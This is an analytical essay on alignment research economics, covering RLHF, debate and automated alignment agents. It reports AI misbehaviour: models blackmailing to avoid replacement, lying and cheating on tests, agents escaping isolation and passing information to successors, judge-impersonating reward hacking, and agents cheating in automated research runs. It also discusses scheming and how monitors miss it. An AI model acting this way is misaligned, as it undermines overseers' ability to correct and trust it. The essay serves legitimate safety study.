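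The sound method costs 22 more than the weak one and is worth 26 more to customers, so a customer who could recognise it would pay for it. Suppose customers can't tell which method a developer has used, and half the agents on sale use each. A customer will pay up to 83 for any agent, the average of 70 and 96. At that price, a developer earns 11 with the sound method and 33 with the weak one. Developers switch to the weak method, and the price falls towards 70, where anyone still using the sound method loses 2 on each sale.

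A cheap method can create this confusion. Without it, a careless developer's agent might leak records in the first week of a trial, and customers would know to buy elsewhere. The cheap method removes the leaks that show up in trials, so the careless developer's product looks like a careful developer's. The replacement effect arises when the developer bears too little of the loss from a failure. In a market for lemons, the customer may bear the whole loss and be willing to pay for the sound method, but has no way to buy it because they can't tell which product uses it.

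Akerlof also discussed institutions that reduce the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licences. If developers in this example guarantee their agents by promising to repay the customer 200 for each failure, every agent is worth 100 to the customer. The sound method then earns its developer 24 and the weak one 20, so developers have a reason to switch back to the sound method. But customers can only claim for failures they notice, so a guarantee doesn't help with a leak that nobody traces to the agent. It also doesn't help with a disaster too large for the developer to pay for.

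Akerlof's sellers also know what they are selling, whereas an AI developer may not know whether its own failure rate is 2% or 15%. His model may therefore fit best inside the company, where a research team may know that its method is better but be unable to prove it to managers who see only test results. Two methods that both pass every test will look equally good to those managers.

### Whether present methods are enough

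All of this assumes that serious faults remain after the visible ones are gone. Hubinger thinks they probably will in future systems, although he considers most current models "pretty well aligned". He would probably trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model released in 2024, over those of a typical person. He worries that researchers have so far faced only easy versions of the problem. People can still read what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable, and misbehaving models have usually written out their bad reasoning in plain words. If alignment only required training away faults that are easy to detect, he would expect developers to succeed.

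At the start of 2024, Hubinger had listed three ways in which a model might come to have bad goals, and estimated the chance that each would prove catastrophic:

- Training on text alone might produce a misaligned model. He gave this 5–10%, and by November 2025 had lowered it to 1–5%.
- Later training might bring out a misaligned character that the model had learned to imitate. He gave this 10–15%. It has happened, but so far only in forms that are easy to spot.
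- Training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, might reward a model for gaining resources and power. He gave this 20–25%, and it remains his main worry, because developers have done little such training yet.

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he recalls being nervous in early 2025, when several new models lied, cheated on programming tests and were willing to blackmail people to avoid replacement. He wrote an internal memo about it that he says "didn't age well". Anthropic's best measure of alignment uses one AI system to tempt a model into misbehaving and another to judge the result. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. Simple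 changes to the training data and rewards nearly eliminated blackmail and similar behaviour in these tests. Models that recognise a test can behave better during it, but Leike thinks this explains only a small part of the improvement. When his team removed some training data that made Opus 4.5 more aware of tests, the model became less aware of them and also less misaligned.

These results are good evidence about the behaviour the tests can cover. Leike accepts that the results don't show what happens when people can no longer understand a model's actions, and he calls that problem unsolved. His team spent much of 2025 on methods for supervising difficult tasks with no clear right answer and made little progress.

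Leike and Hubinger therefore agree about current models and about what remains unsolved, but they disagree about how far the recent progress will extend. Leike expects gradual progress toward an AI system that does alignment research as well as people do. He thinks people could still check its work, and that it could then take on the harder problem. Hubinger supports the same plan, but thinks the hard problems may arise while research still depends heavily on people, or may have to be solved before anyone can trust the AI researcher. Both work for a company that sells these models, so they have a commercial reason to sound reassuring, but also a professional reason to say that the work isn't finished.

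### Researchers who changed course

Garriga-Alonso went further than either. He argued in *Alignment will happen by default* that models learn what good behaviour is from human text, that training easily steers them towards it, and that each aligned model can help align the next. He wasn't fully convinced, but thought "the tools we have now will probably suffice". Transformer reports that he quit his safety job that December.

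Garriga-Alonso's exchange with Hubinger was largely about whether each model can supervise its successor. Garriga-Alonso cited an experiment in which people with an AI assistant did better than either alone. Another commenter replied that people and AI systems had complementary skills at the time, so the result may not hold once AI is better at everything. Hubinger argued that AI capabilities grow exponentially, so the gap between one model and the next keeps widening. A commenter who had worked on an index of AI capabilities answered that the index rises linearly, and that whether progress looks exponential depends on the choice of units. Hubinger also reported that Anthropic still relied extensively on human review to catch alignment problems. In the debate *Will we get alignment by default*, the safety researcher Simon Lermen argued that there may be only one chance to get alignment right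 and that current methods are too weak to scale.

Garriga-Alonso's departure fits the third claim in the concern, because the success of current methods led him to stop work on more speculative ones. Whether this did any harm depends on the first claim. If current methods are adequate, he was right to change his mind and free his time for something more useful. Otherwise, his departure is an example of substitution, even though he was careful and acted in good faith. The good behaviour of current models doesn't settle the question, since both he and Hubinger would expect it. The most useful evidence would come from cases where their expectations differ, such as models trained on long tasks.

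He still supports some alignment work. In *Adrià Garriga-Alonso*, his mentor profile for the MATS research training programme, he calls the alignment of current models "basically solved", but proposes experiments on models that are trained heavily for results or that keep learning after release. He had also told Hubinger that Anthropic should continue its alignment work while researchers elsewhere moved on to something else, and that if everyone in the field quit at once, "we'd be in terrible shape". He is therefore a less clear example of someone settling for a good-enough method than his resignation suggests.

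David Dalrymple changed his mind more than Hubinger did. He lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. Moving from the middle of the first range to the middle of the second requires evidence about 12 times as likely in a world where AI doesn't cause extinction as in one where it does. Hubinger's revision on text-only training requires a ratio of less than three, though it concerns only one threat. Transformer reports that Dalrymple had found current models more aligned than he expected and was optimistic about using weaker AI systems to monitor stronger ones. Even if his new figure is right and justifies worrying less, a 5–8% chance of extinction is still an enormous risk, so a better method would be worth a great deal.

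### After the incidents of 2026

The July attack counts against the strongest versions of optimism. Garriga-Alonso had written in 2025 that nobody had observed models scheming to take over. In NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), outside investigators describe more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that escaped isolation over several months, found ways to communicate and passed information to later agents. One investigator, Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation nonprofit METR, felt that the attack was more than halfway to a full AI takeover compared with incidents six months earlier. The agents were running with reduced safeguards in a test of their hacking skills, so the attack is weaker evidence of how the public versions behave. *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* argued that better containment wouldn't be enough and that developers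 needed to fix the training itself, which nobody knew how to do.

In September, Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon's warnings. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* reports that he also put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Given his earlier estimates, it isn't clear that he changed his mind. Leike, Garriga-Alonso and Dalrymple do not appear to have said publicly whether the incidents changed their minds.

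Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during security tests, after a configuration error connected them to the internet although their instructions described a simulation. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company told Congress that the error explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later backed away from that claim. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic says that its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents. It missed a fourth, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, because it left out some transcripts from tests with internet access. That incident took place in January, the month Leike published his essay, and Anthropic didn't find it until August, even though the evidence was in records that people could read. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then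 found no others as serious.

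## Human feedback training and the methods meant to follow it

RLHF is the best test so far of whether good-enough alignment methods crowd out better ones, because its developers had said they meant it as a first step towards scalable oversight. If the later methods came late or not at all, RLHF's success may be the reason, but there are other possible explanations.

### What RLHF was for

Christiano began working on RLHF at OpenAI in 2017. By his own account, he already expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people struggle to judge the consequences of an AI system's actions. The remedies that interested him all required a model to learn from expensive human judgements. Most machine learning researchers he talked to thought even that was impractical, so he set out to show that it worked. He planned to have RLHF running on language models in the first half of 2018 and a prototype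 of iterated amplification around the end of that year. He later said both estimates were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

Christiano's colleague Geoffrey Irving also wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it, in his case with debate. Both men worked on *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which says that language is particularly important when an AI agent has to communicate with a person to help them supervise it more accurately. The paper cites the original papers on amplification, debate and reward modelling. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), from DeepMind, had proposed learning what users want by interacting with them, and had discussed how to extend this to more complex tasks. Christiano gave his full account of the plan only in 2023, after critics had attacked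 the work, but these papers show that the plan predated the criticism.

In outline, the three planned methods work like this:

- **Iterated amplification:** A person splits a hard task into easier ones and hands them to copies of the current model. Developers then train a new model to produce by itself what the person and the copies produced together. The person moves on to harder tasks with copies of the new model, and the cycle repeats.
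- **Debate:** Two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers, and training rewards the one that persuades a judge. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, so the honest side should tend to win even if the judge couldn't have found the answer alone.
- **Recursive reward modelling:** Developers train a first agent with ordinary human feedback. That agent helps people evaluate a second agent's work on a harder task, the second helps them evaluate a third, and so on.

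None of these methods was a finished design. Richard Ngo agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the case for amplification hides the hard part of the problem in the interactions between the copies. In recursive reward modelling, each level relies on feedback from the level below, so an undetected mistake could pass to the levels above. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) adds that people would need tools good enough to catch deception in the agents and the reward models.

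### The result that made it attractive to companies

In early work on training language models with RLHF, Ziegler and colleagues needed only 5,000 human comparisons to teach a model to continue stories in a given style, and people preferred its writing to the original model's 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summaries, where the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source even after 60,000 comparisons. Some raters had treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy, and the researchers suspected that the model had learned to copy for this reason.

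*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's outputs. It used about 13,000 prompts for the examples, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for the final stage of training. Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs 85% of the time. On tasks where every fact should have come from the supplied text, 21% of InstructGPT's outputs contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

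A model with less than a hundredth of the parameters costs far less to run, so a company could please its customers more while spending less. Most of the prompts came from people already using OpenAI's models, so the gains were in work that users wanted. The alignment tax was also small, because although RLHF lowered scores on several language tests, mixing in some of the original training removed much of the loss without making raters like the model less. By 2022, companies no longer needed a safety argument to invest in RLHF, though they have since added other kinds of training.

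By then the OpenAI team had split. Christiano recalls that some members began applying RLHF to products and became a separate team, while others began studying tasks that people could judge only if AI helped them with the parts. He left at the start of 2021 to work on theory, and Leike took over.

### Ngo's charge

In *What just happened?*, Ngo recalls that Christiano, Irving and Leike justified RLHF as a step towards the next thing in scalable oversight. He says that, to a first approximation, "this next thing never came". He knows of only two attempts at more principled oversight research at OpenAI, and neither got very far. He also thinks the RLHF papers contain very little that a far-sighted researcher interested only in more capable AI would have done differently. For example, Christiano's case for amplification relied on imitation of people being safe, but the researchers added reinforcement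 learning because it performed better.

Ngo says that AI feedback took the place of the missing methods that were meant to follow human feedback training. Anthropic replaced human ratings with a model's ratings in a method called Constitutional AI, and then used models to write evaluations, search for faults in other models and help answer questions. Ngo suspects that Anthropic now relies on AI help so widely and haphazardly that it cannot reliably tell whether its current models are deceiving it. He worked at OpenAI, so he is a better witness to what happened there than to Anthropic's methods, which he describes from outside.

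Amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling all use AI systems to help judge work, so AI feedback is not by itself a departure from the plan. In those methods, the AI's help was supposed to let a person reach a better verdict, by following an argument or checking one piece of the work. In plain AI feedback, the model's verdict replaces the person's. This costs much less, but nobody finds out about the mistakes that the judging model shares with the model being trained.

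Ngo's explanation for the missing step also differs from substitution. He mainly blames researchers' wish to do something that felt important, and the money, prestige and closeness to power that came with it. On that account, they might have neglected scalable oversight for some other exciting project even if RLHF had satisfied nobody. His essay is evidence that the better methods are missing, but weaker evidence that RLHF's success is the cause.

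### Christiano's defence and Habryka's replies

Christiano had answered similar criticism in January 2023. He argued mainly that RLHF is a prerequisite for later methods such as debate and recursive reward modelling, which use the same machinery. Researchers who propose a fix for a subtle fault will also convince few people until someone has tried the obvious method and seen it fail. He added that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway, or something cruder that did nearly the same thing. Without it, he argued, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt once they noticed.

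Critics had said that RLHF lets developers cover up faults they would otherwise have to fix properly. Christiano replied that developers without RLHF would have used other shortcuts, and that the critics were far too optimistic about how often shallow problems force people to find deep solutions. If he is right, developers who give up one shortcut usually turn to another, so giving up RLHF would have done little to advance debate as an alignment method.

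Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disputed how inevitable RLHF was. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He also noted that no other company focused on capabilities had built its own version, except Anthropic, which had hired many of the same people. Christiano named John Schulman, who had been at OpenAI from the start, as someone who would have worked on RLHF anyway. Habryka was unconvinced because Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have held back if Christiano had argued that RLHF would speed up commercial AI.

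Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success mostly to factors other than RLHF. OpenAI had trained it to talk directly with users as an assistant and made it much easier to try, and the public hadn't appreciated how good GPT-3 was or how far models had come since. He thought training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect. The evidence is mixed. Against him, Ngo cites the InstructGPT result, in which raters preferred a smaller model trained with RLHF to a larger model that Ngo takes to have been trained on example answers. But Ouyang and colleagues describe the larger model only as GPT-3, so the comparison can't show what RLHF added to such examples. They also report that raters preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time to a baseline that was trained on example answers, which is better evidence for Ngo. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, told Ngo that the smaller model's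 win over GPT-3 was probably inflated because the model had learned to please those particular raters. However, raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in early 2023. Habryka later took this as a sign that a chatbot without RLHF was not commercially viable, relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney. Another commenter thought Microsoft had just done a bad job, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not.

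Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the size of ChatGPT's effect than they first appeared to. Habryka credited ChatGPT with about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano was willing to accept that figure once Habryka explained that he meant $10 billion out of $200–500 billion, or 2–5%. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. These guesses cover only one product launch and don't measure how RLHF affected work on better methods.

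Another commenter argued that if others were about to develop RLHF, Christiano's work did little good as well as little harm. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters. For scalable oversight, however, an early start helps only if researchers can use the extra time, and Christiano conceded that they mostly couldn't. He had expected debate and related methods to start working on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He called this the most compelling argument against the value of his work, because researchers could have studied methods that work on small models while they waited for others to build RLHF.

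### Marks's answers

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, answered Ngo in the comments on *What just happened?*. He thinks researchers were right to study RLHF first, because they could not have understood debate without it. If a model trained with debate had improved, they would not have known whether the arguments had helped or the improvement came entirely from the human labels. Ngo replied that asking only whether a method works teaches researchers very little, and that they could learn a great deal by studying debate out of curiosity.

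Marks also rejects the idea that this line of research achieved almost nothing. Current models could do a lot of damage and mostly don't. They usually reason in text that people can read, and they are useful for work that has no checkable answer, such as investigating an incident and writing it up. Ngo accepts that much has gone better than expected, but thinks this was mostly luck. Marks agrees there has been plenty of luck and wants a more careful accounting of what safety work contributed. He follows much the same approach as Christiano and Leike did, and says he would change it if it turned out to have made things worse.

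Marks also argues that when alignment work makes a product more valuable, a company can often assign it to staff who aren't especially concerned about safety. Safety researchers who do that work instead may add little, because the company would have found someone else, and they have less time for problems that nobody else would take up. Marks still thinks that many of them should spend some time on commercial systems, partly to learn how to put later safety methods into practice. His defence of studying RLHF first is convincing for the years before 2020, but it does less to explain why the next step took so long afterwards.

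### What researchers have found since

Debate has the clearest published record of the three methods. In studies up to 2024, it helped mainly when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Otherwise, judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question directly.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers an explanation for the mixed results. On code and logic problems, a critic helped the judge only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the criticisms as claims to check. In judge-critic pairings where debate didn't help, the judge itself checked less of the work after seeing the criticisms.

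In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges and 507 people. Each person chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical development, such as mirror life, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. For comparison, some people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, whether or not it was true. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken view of the general topic.

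| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, after questioning one adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people, with a weighted vote after a debate | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85% | 79% |

The results for people are encouraging but modest. Those who read debates started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of their gain may just be a return to chance. The gap between 58% with debate and 49% with an adviser is a fairer measure of the benefit. Carro and colleagues also report a gain on related questions, but it was small and not statistically significant. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was not quite significant either, but debate gave AI judges no comparable gain in most settings. That is a problem for any company hoping to save money by using a weaker model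 as the judge.

Debate also depends on honesty being an advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models were most persuasive when they defended what they believed, which supports the basic idea. But models sometimes produced more elaborate and higher-quality arguments for the side they didn't believe. In some of the groups of similar AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it.

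These experiments mostly use debate as an aid to judgement. The original plan was to train models with it, which is harder because the model gets many chances to learn what fools the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this kind of training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model to solve difficult mathematics problems and had a weaker model judge its solutions. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic that attacked the solution before the judge voted. The judge voted eight times, and the solver and the critic split the reward, so six votes for the solver gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In these two versions, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

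Without a critic, the model learned to write comments that impersonated the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic, and then held steady. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the higher peak, because a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

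They got this result only after limiting how much the critic could write. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by being long-winded. They think a model trained with debate will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict the players. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy rose but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Debate training also takes more steps than ordinary AI feedback, and Kenton and colleagues tested it only on mathematics. Their work still shows that "never came" is too strong a description of the research, even though getting from the proposal to this result took eight years.

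For amplification and recursive reward modelling, *Human-AI Complementarity* could point to no evaluations on realistic tasks as of 2025.

### Why the next step is late

Technical difficulty is the best-supported explanation for the slow progress of these methods. Christiano's methods needed far larger models than he expected, and debate still works only under fairly narrow conditions. Leike's team at Anthropic spent much of 2025 on supervising difficult tasks with no clear right answer and made little progress, so money and support were not enough. Universities have no product that a better method would displace, so the replacement effect doesn't hold them back. Yet Carro and colleagues, most of whom work at universities and public research institutes, also got mixed results. But a hard problem takes longer when fewer people work on it, so difficulty doesn't rule out substitution.

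Lack of need probably also explains part of the delay. If developers have the correct answers to a set of problems, they can train on those answers directly and don't need debate. If ordinary raters can judge the work, RLHF may be enough. Scalable oversight matters for the remaining tasks, whose share grows as AI systems take on longer and more specialised work. Ngo expects grading tasks without checkable answers to become the next big obstacle to more capable AI. Companies would then have a commercial reason to develop better oversight, whatever they think about safety.

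He adds that most of this work will probably be good enough to produce training data for current models, but not to oversee much stronger ones. The same concern would then apply again, this time to a simple, cheap form of scalable oversight. Recent experiments show how this could happen. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a single critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate at lower cost, and further rounds made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues also saw no advantage in a second round with their ordinary judge. But when they weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, letting the solver reply to the critic made the verdicts more reliable and the solutions more accurate. A real gap in ability might have a different effect from this artificial one. A company that tests debate with a fairly strong judge could reasonably drop the extra round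 to save money, and then lack it when its models are further ahead of the judge.

There is less evidence for substitution. Some of OpenAI's team moved from RLHF research to products, and the heads of its alignment team led the InstructGPT project, which must have taken time from other work. But other members went on to study oversight, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have people working on it now. Nobody has published evidence that a manager turned down a promising oversight project because RLHF was working well. RLHF may also have led to more oversight research than it displaced, since debate training needs similar tools and few researchers took the general approach seriously before 2017.

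A company's managers may not be able to tell whether a good-enough method has crowded out a better one or the better one isn't needed, because in both cases they see a model that behaves well and spend their money elsewhere.

A direct comparison would help settle whether current methods are adequate. Researchers could choose tasks that experts can check but ordinary raters can't, then train one model with current methods and another with debate at the same cost. If the experts found few serious errors in the first model's work, debate would be unnecessary for those tasks. If they found many in both models' work, debate would not yet be a better method. Companies that ignored debate would be missing a better method only if the second model did clearly better.

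To find out why projects ended, outsiders would need company records showing how many people and how much computing power went to oversight research before and after RLHF entered products, and what results the projects were getting when managers stopped funding them. Cuts to projects that were still improving would suggest that RLHF had displaced them, especially if managers gave its success as their reason. If results stalled while funding continued, that would suggest the research was technically difficult.

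Published research cannot replace those records and may understate how much oversight work companies do. Marks says he publishes less than he used to. Some of his work applies obvious techniques to problems specific to Anthropic's training, some involves confidential details, and some makes the models more valuable, so to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who worry more about competitors. Anthropic could be using better oversight methods than its papers describe, or it could have tried them and given up. Companies could narrow this down in system cards, the reports they release with new models, by naming the oversight methods used in training, stating how much of the training relied on them, and comparing results with and without them.

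## Automated alignment research as a supply of cheap fixes

People took years to develop RLHF and debate. AI agents can now propose an alignment method, run the experiment and measure the result within hours. They are most useful when a test can score each attempt, because they can then try hundreds of ideas and keep the best one without waiting for a person. Without such a test, someone has to read and judge each attempt, which limits how fast the research can go.

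Agents could therefore make some alignment fixes very easy to produce, while other problems take as long to solve as before. Developers would have more good-enough fixes to choose from, and through the replacement effect, each one would reduce what a better method is worth to them.

### The Anthropic Fellows study

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how well agents do when every attempt gets a score. The study came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program. It covers ten faults that public benchmarks already measure. For each fault, the researchers picked a small open model, with two to seven billion parameters, that had plenty of room to improve. The research then ran in a loop:

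1. Four agents read the literature and write a shared survey of existing methods.
2. Five research agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, work on the fault in parallel. Each agent chooses a method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor, also built on Opus 4.8, reads the code and rejects methods that break the rules. Agents may not train on benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.
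4. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scores the trained model. The agent posts the score and the code where the other four can build on them, then starts again.

A run lasts up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop improving.

The study measures success as "safety headroom closed", the share of the gap between the old score and a perfect score that a method closes. For one benchmark it is (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score), so a model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. Each fault has three to five benchmarks, and the agents try to raise the geometric mean of the results. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps gets 40%, although the ordinary average would be 57%. If any benchmark doesn't improve, the method gets zero.

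*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the August version by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, charts a result for each fault. The last column shows the highest-scoring idea from a group of human researchers, even if that idea failed a check on the model's other abilities.

| Fault | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by best agent method | Gap closed by best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
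| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% | 0% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | 68% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% | 15% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 10% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 0% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't | 57% | no ideas |
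| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% | 23% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | no ideas |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | no ideas |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 12% |

The agents nearly eliminated reward hacking on the benchmarks after 44 attempts, but 221 attempts to reduce sycophancy closed only about a quarter of the gap.

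### Whether the fixes generalised

An agent given only its benchmark scores could find a method that works only on those benchmarks. Chen and colleagues therefore kept one benchmark for each fault hidden from the agents. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model generates scenarios to elicit bad behaviour from another. In Petri conversations of one, three and five turns, the chosen methods reduced the bad behaviour for almost every fault. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

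This is good evidence that the agents changed the models' behaviour and didn't just learn the tests. It is weaker evidence about faults that nobody has described, because the researchers chose hidden benchmarks that involve the same mechanism as the visible ones. They treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, for example, and accept that a fix for one may not work on the other. When agents optimised a single benchmark, their method didn't generalise, so somebody has to supply several good tests of a fault before agents can fix it cheaply. For each benchmark they considered, the researchers read about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand.

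The fixes also lowered scores for following instructions in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but their samples were so small that the check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, nevertheless describes the fixes as improving the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities". A drop of ten points would be a substantial alignment tax for a model that has to follow a customer's instructions.

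The claims became more modest between versions. The August title described automated researchers as able to "reliably" mitigate alignment failures, while the later title drops that word and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The abstract changed from "preserving" general capability to "largely preserving" it, and now specifies that the human researchers' methods were "one-shot". In August, Chen and colleagues wrote that an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works. They now refer to benchmarks and evaluations specified in advance, which leaves room for the people who specify them to be wrong. The later version also omits a citation to Anthropic's report on its security-test incidents, which accompanied the August version's warning that some dangerous failures have no benchmark. The main figures are the same in both.

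### Agents and experienced researchers

The human ideas came from 28 researchers who had worked in technical AI safety for two and a half years on average. All of them had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. This took 6.4 hours on average and 14.5 hours for jailbreaks, the longest. On deception, Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the human ideas averaged 20%.

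The comparison favours the agents because they could see their scores and try again, while the researchers could not. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which makes it look somewhat better than it is. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

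The agents are still about nine times cheaper than the researchers, before counting the cost of training the target models or building the benchmarks. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $128. The researchers earned $150 an hour, or $1,200 for a full eight hours.

The agents mostly improved methods that people had already published. On sycophancy, 98% of their attempts trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a technique from 2023. Starting the agents from a human researcher's idea made no measurable difference. When the researchers required more novel methods, Petri audit results got much better for power seeking and worse for sycophancy. So far, the study shows agents making known kinds of fix cheaper and better, with little sign that they would come up with a method like debate without being asked.

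### A test on a commercial model

Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent could create training data but could not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap with about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Anthropic calls the agent's data roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure.

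The agent had optimised for the same Petri audit that produced those two percentages, and the audit covers only the ten faults. Anthropic's full training presumably has to prevent many others. Without knowing this, a manager who saw only the percentages might reasonably ask why the company pays for the rest of its alignment training. The researchers didn't check whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, where Hubinger expects the most serious trouble. The result is also weak evidence about aligning much stronger successors, since the two models have similar scores on a general index of AI capabilities (156 and 158).

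Even when agents had a score to aim at, the researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a plan that broke the rules. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the researchers note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

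A report from the AI safety group Arcadia Impact, *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, describes similar problems. Each run produced a couple of hundred code submissions full of jargon, and researchers who looked through them often got the wrong impression. The scores agents were maximising also often did not reflect the alignment question people had wanted to answer.

### Research without a score

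In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In the easiest domains, success means a number goes up. Most empirical science is harder to evaluate because people have to decide what an experiment shows, but further experiments can correct them. In conceptual research, people can only think about a claim and argue over it. His main examples are philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, and he thinks people have a fairly weak record of judging work in both.

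Alignment research includes all of these. The Anthropic study is close to the "number go up" end. Conceptual work includes describing threats that nobody has observed and criticising methods that nobody can test yet. Carlsmith also counts the original proposals for amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling as conceptual work, although researchers have since found ways to test debate. If he is right, the better methods began as the kind of research that agents are least likely to make easy.

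In May 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute made a more specific argument in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026). The paper considers a plan in which each generation of agents works out how to align the next. Before each handover, people and agents combine everything they know into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the chance that the next agent is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). The paper argues that even if the current agents are not scheming, honest mistakes could lead people to deploy a dangerous successor.

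The assessment depends on judgements that nobody can score. Researchers can't put an agent in a position to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or deliberately misaligned models. They then have to decide how much these reveal and combine many such results. Bowkis and colleagues call work like this "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", because it has no clear criteria for success and human judgement of it is systematically flawed.

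People make mistakes on such tasks too, but the paper gives several reasons why agents' mistakes would be harder to find. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents can also make mistakes that no person would think to check for, such as giving a test of scheming a file name that reveals its purpose to the model taking it. They can produce more research than people have time to read, and they may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow.

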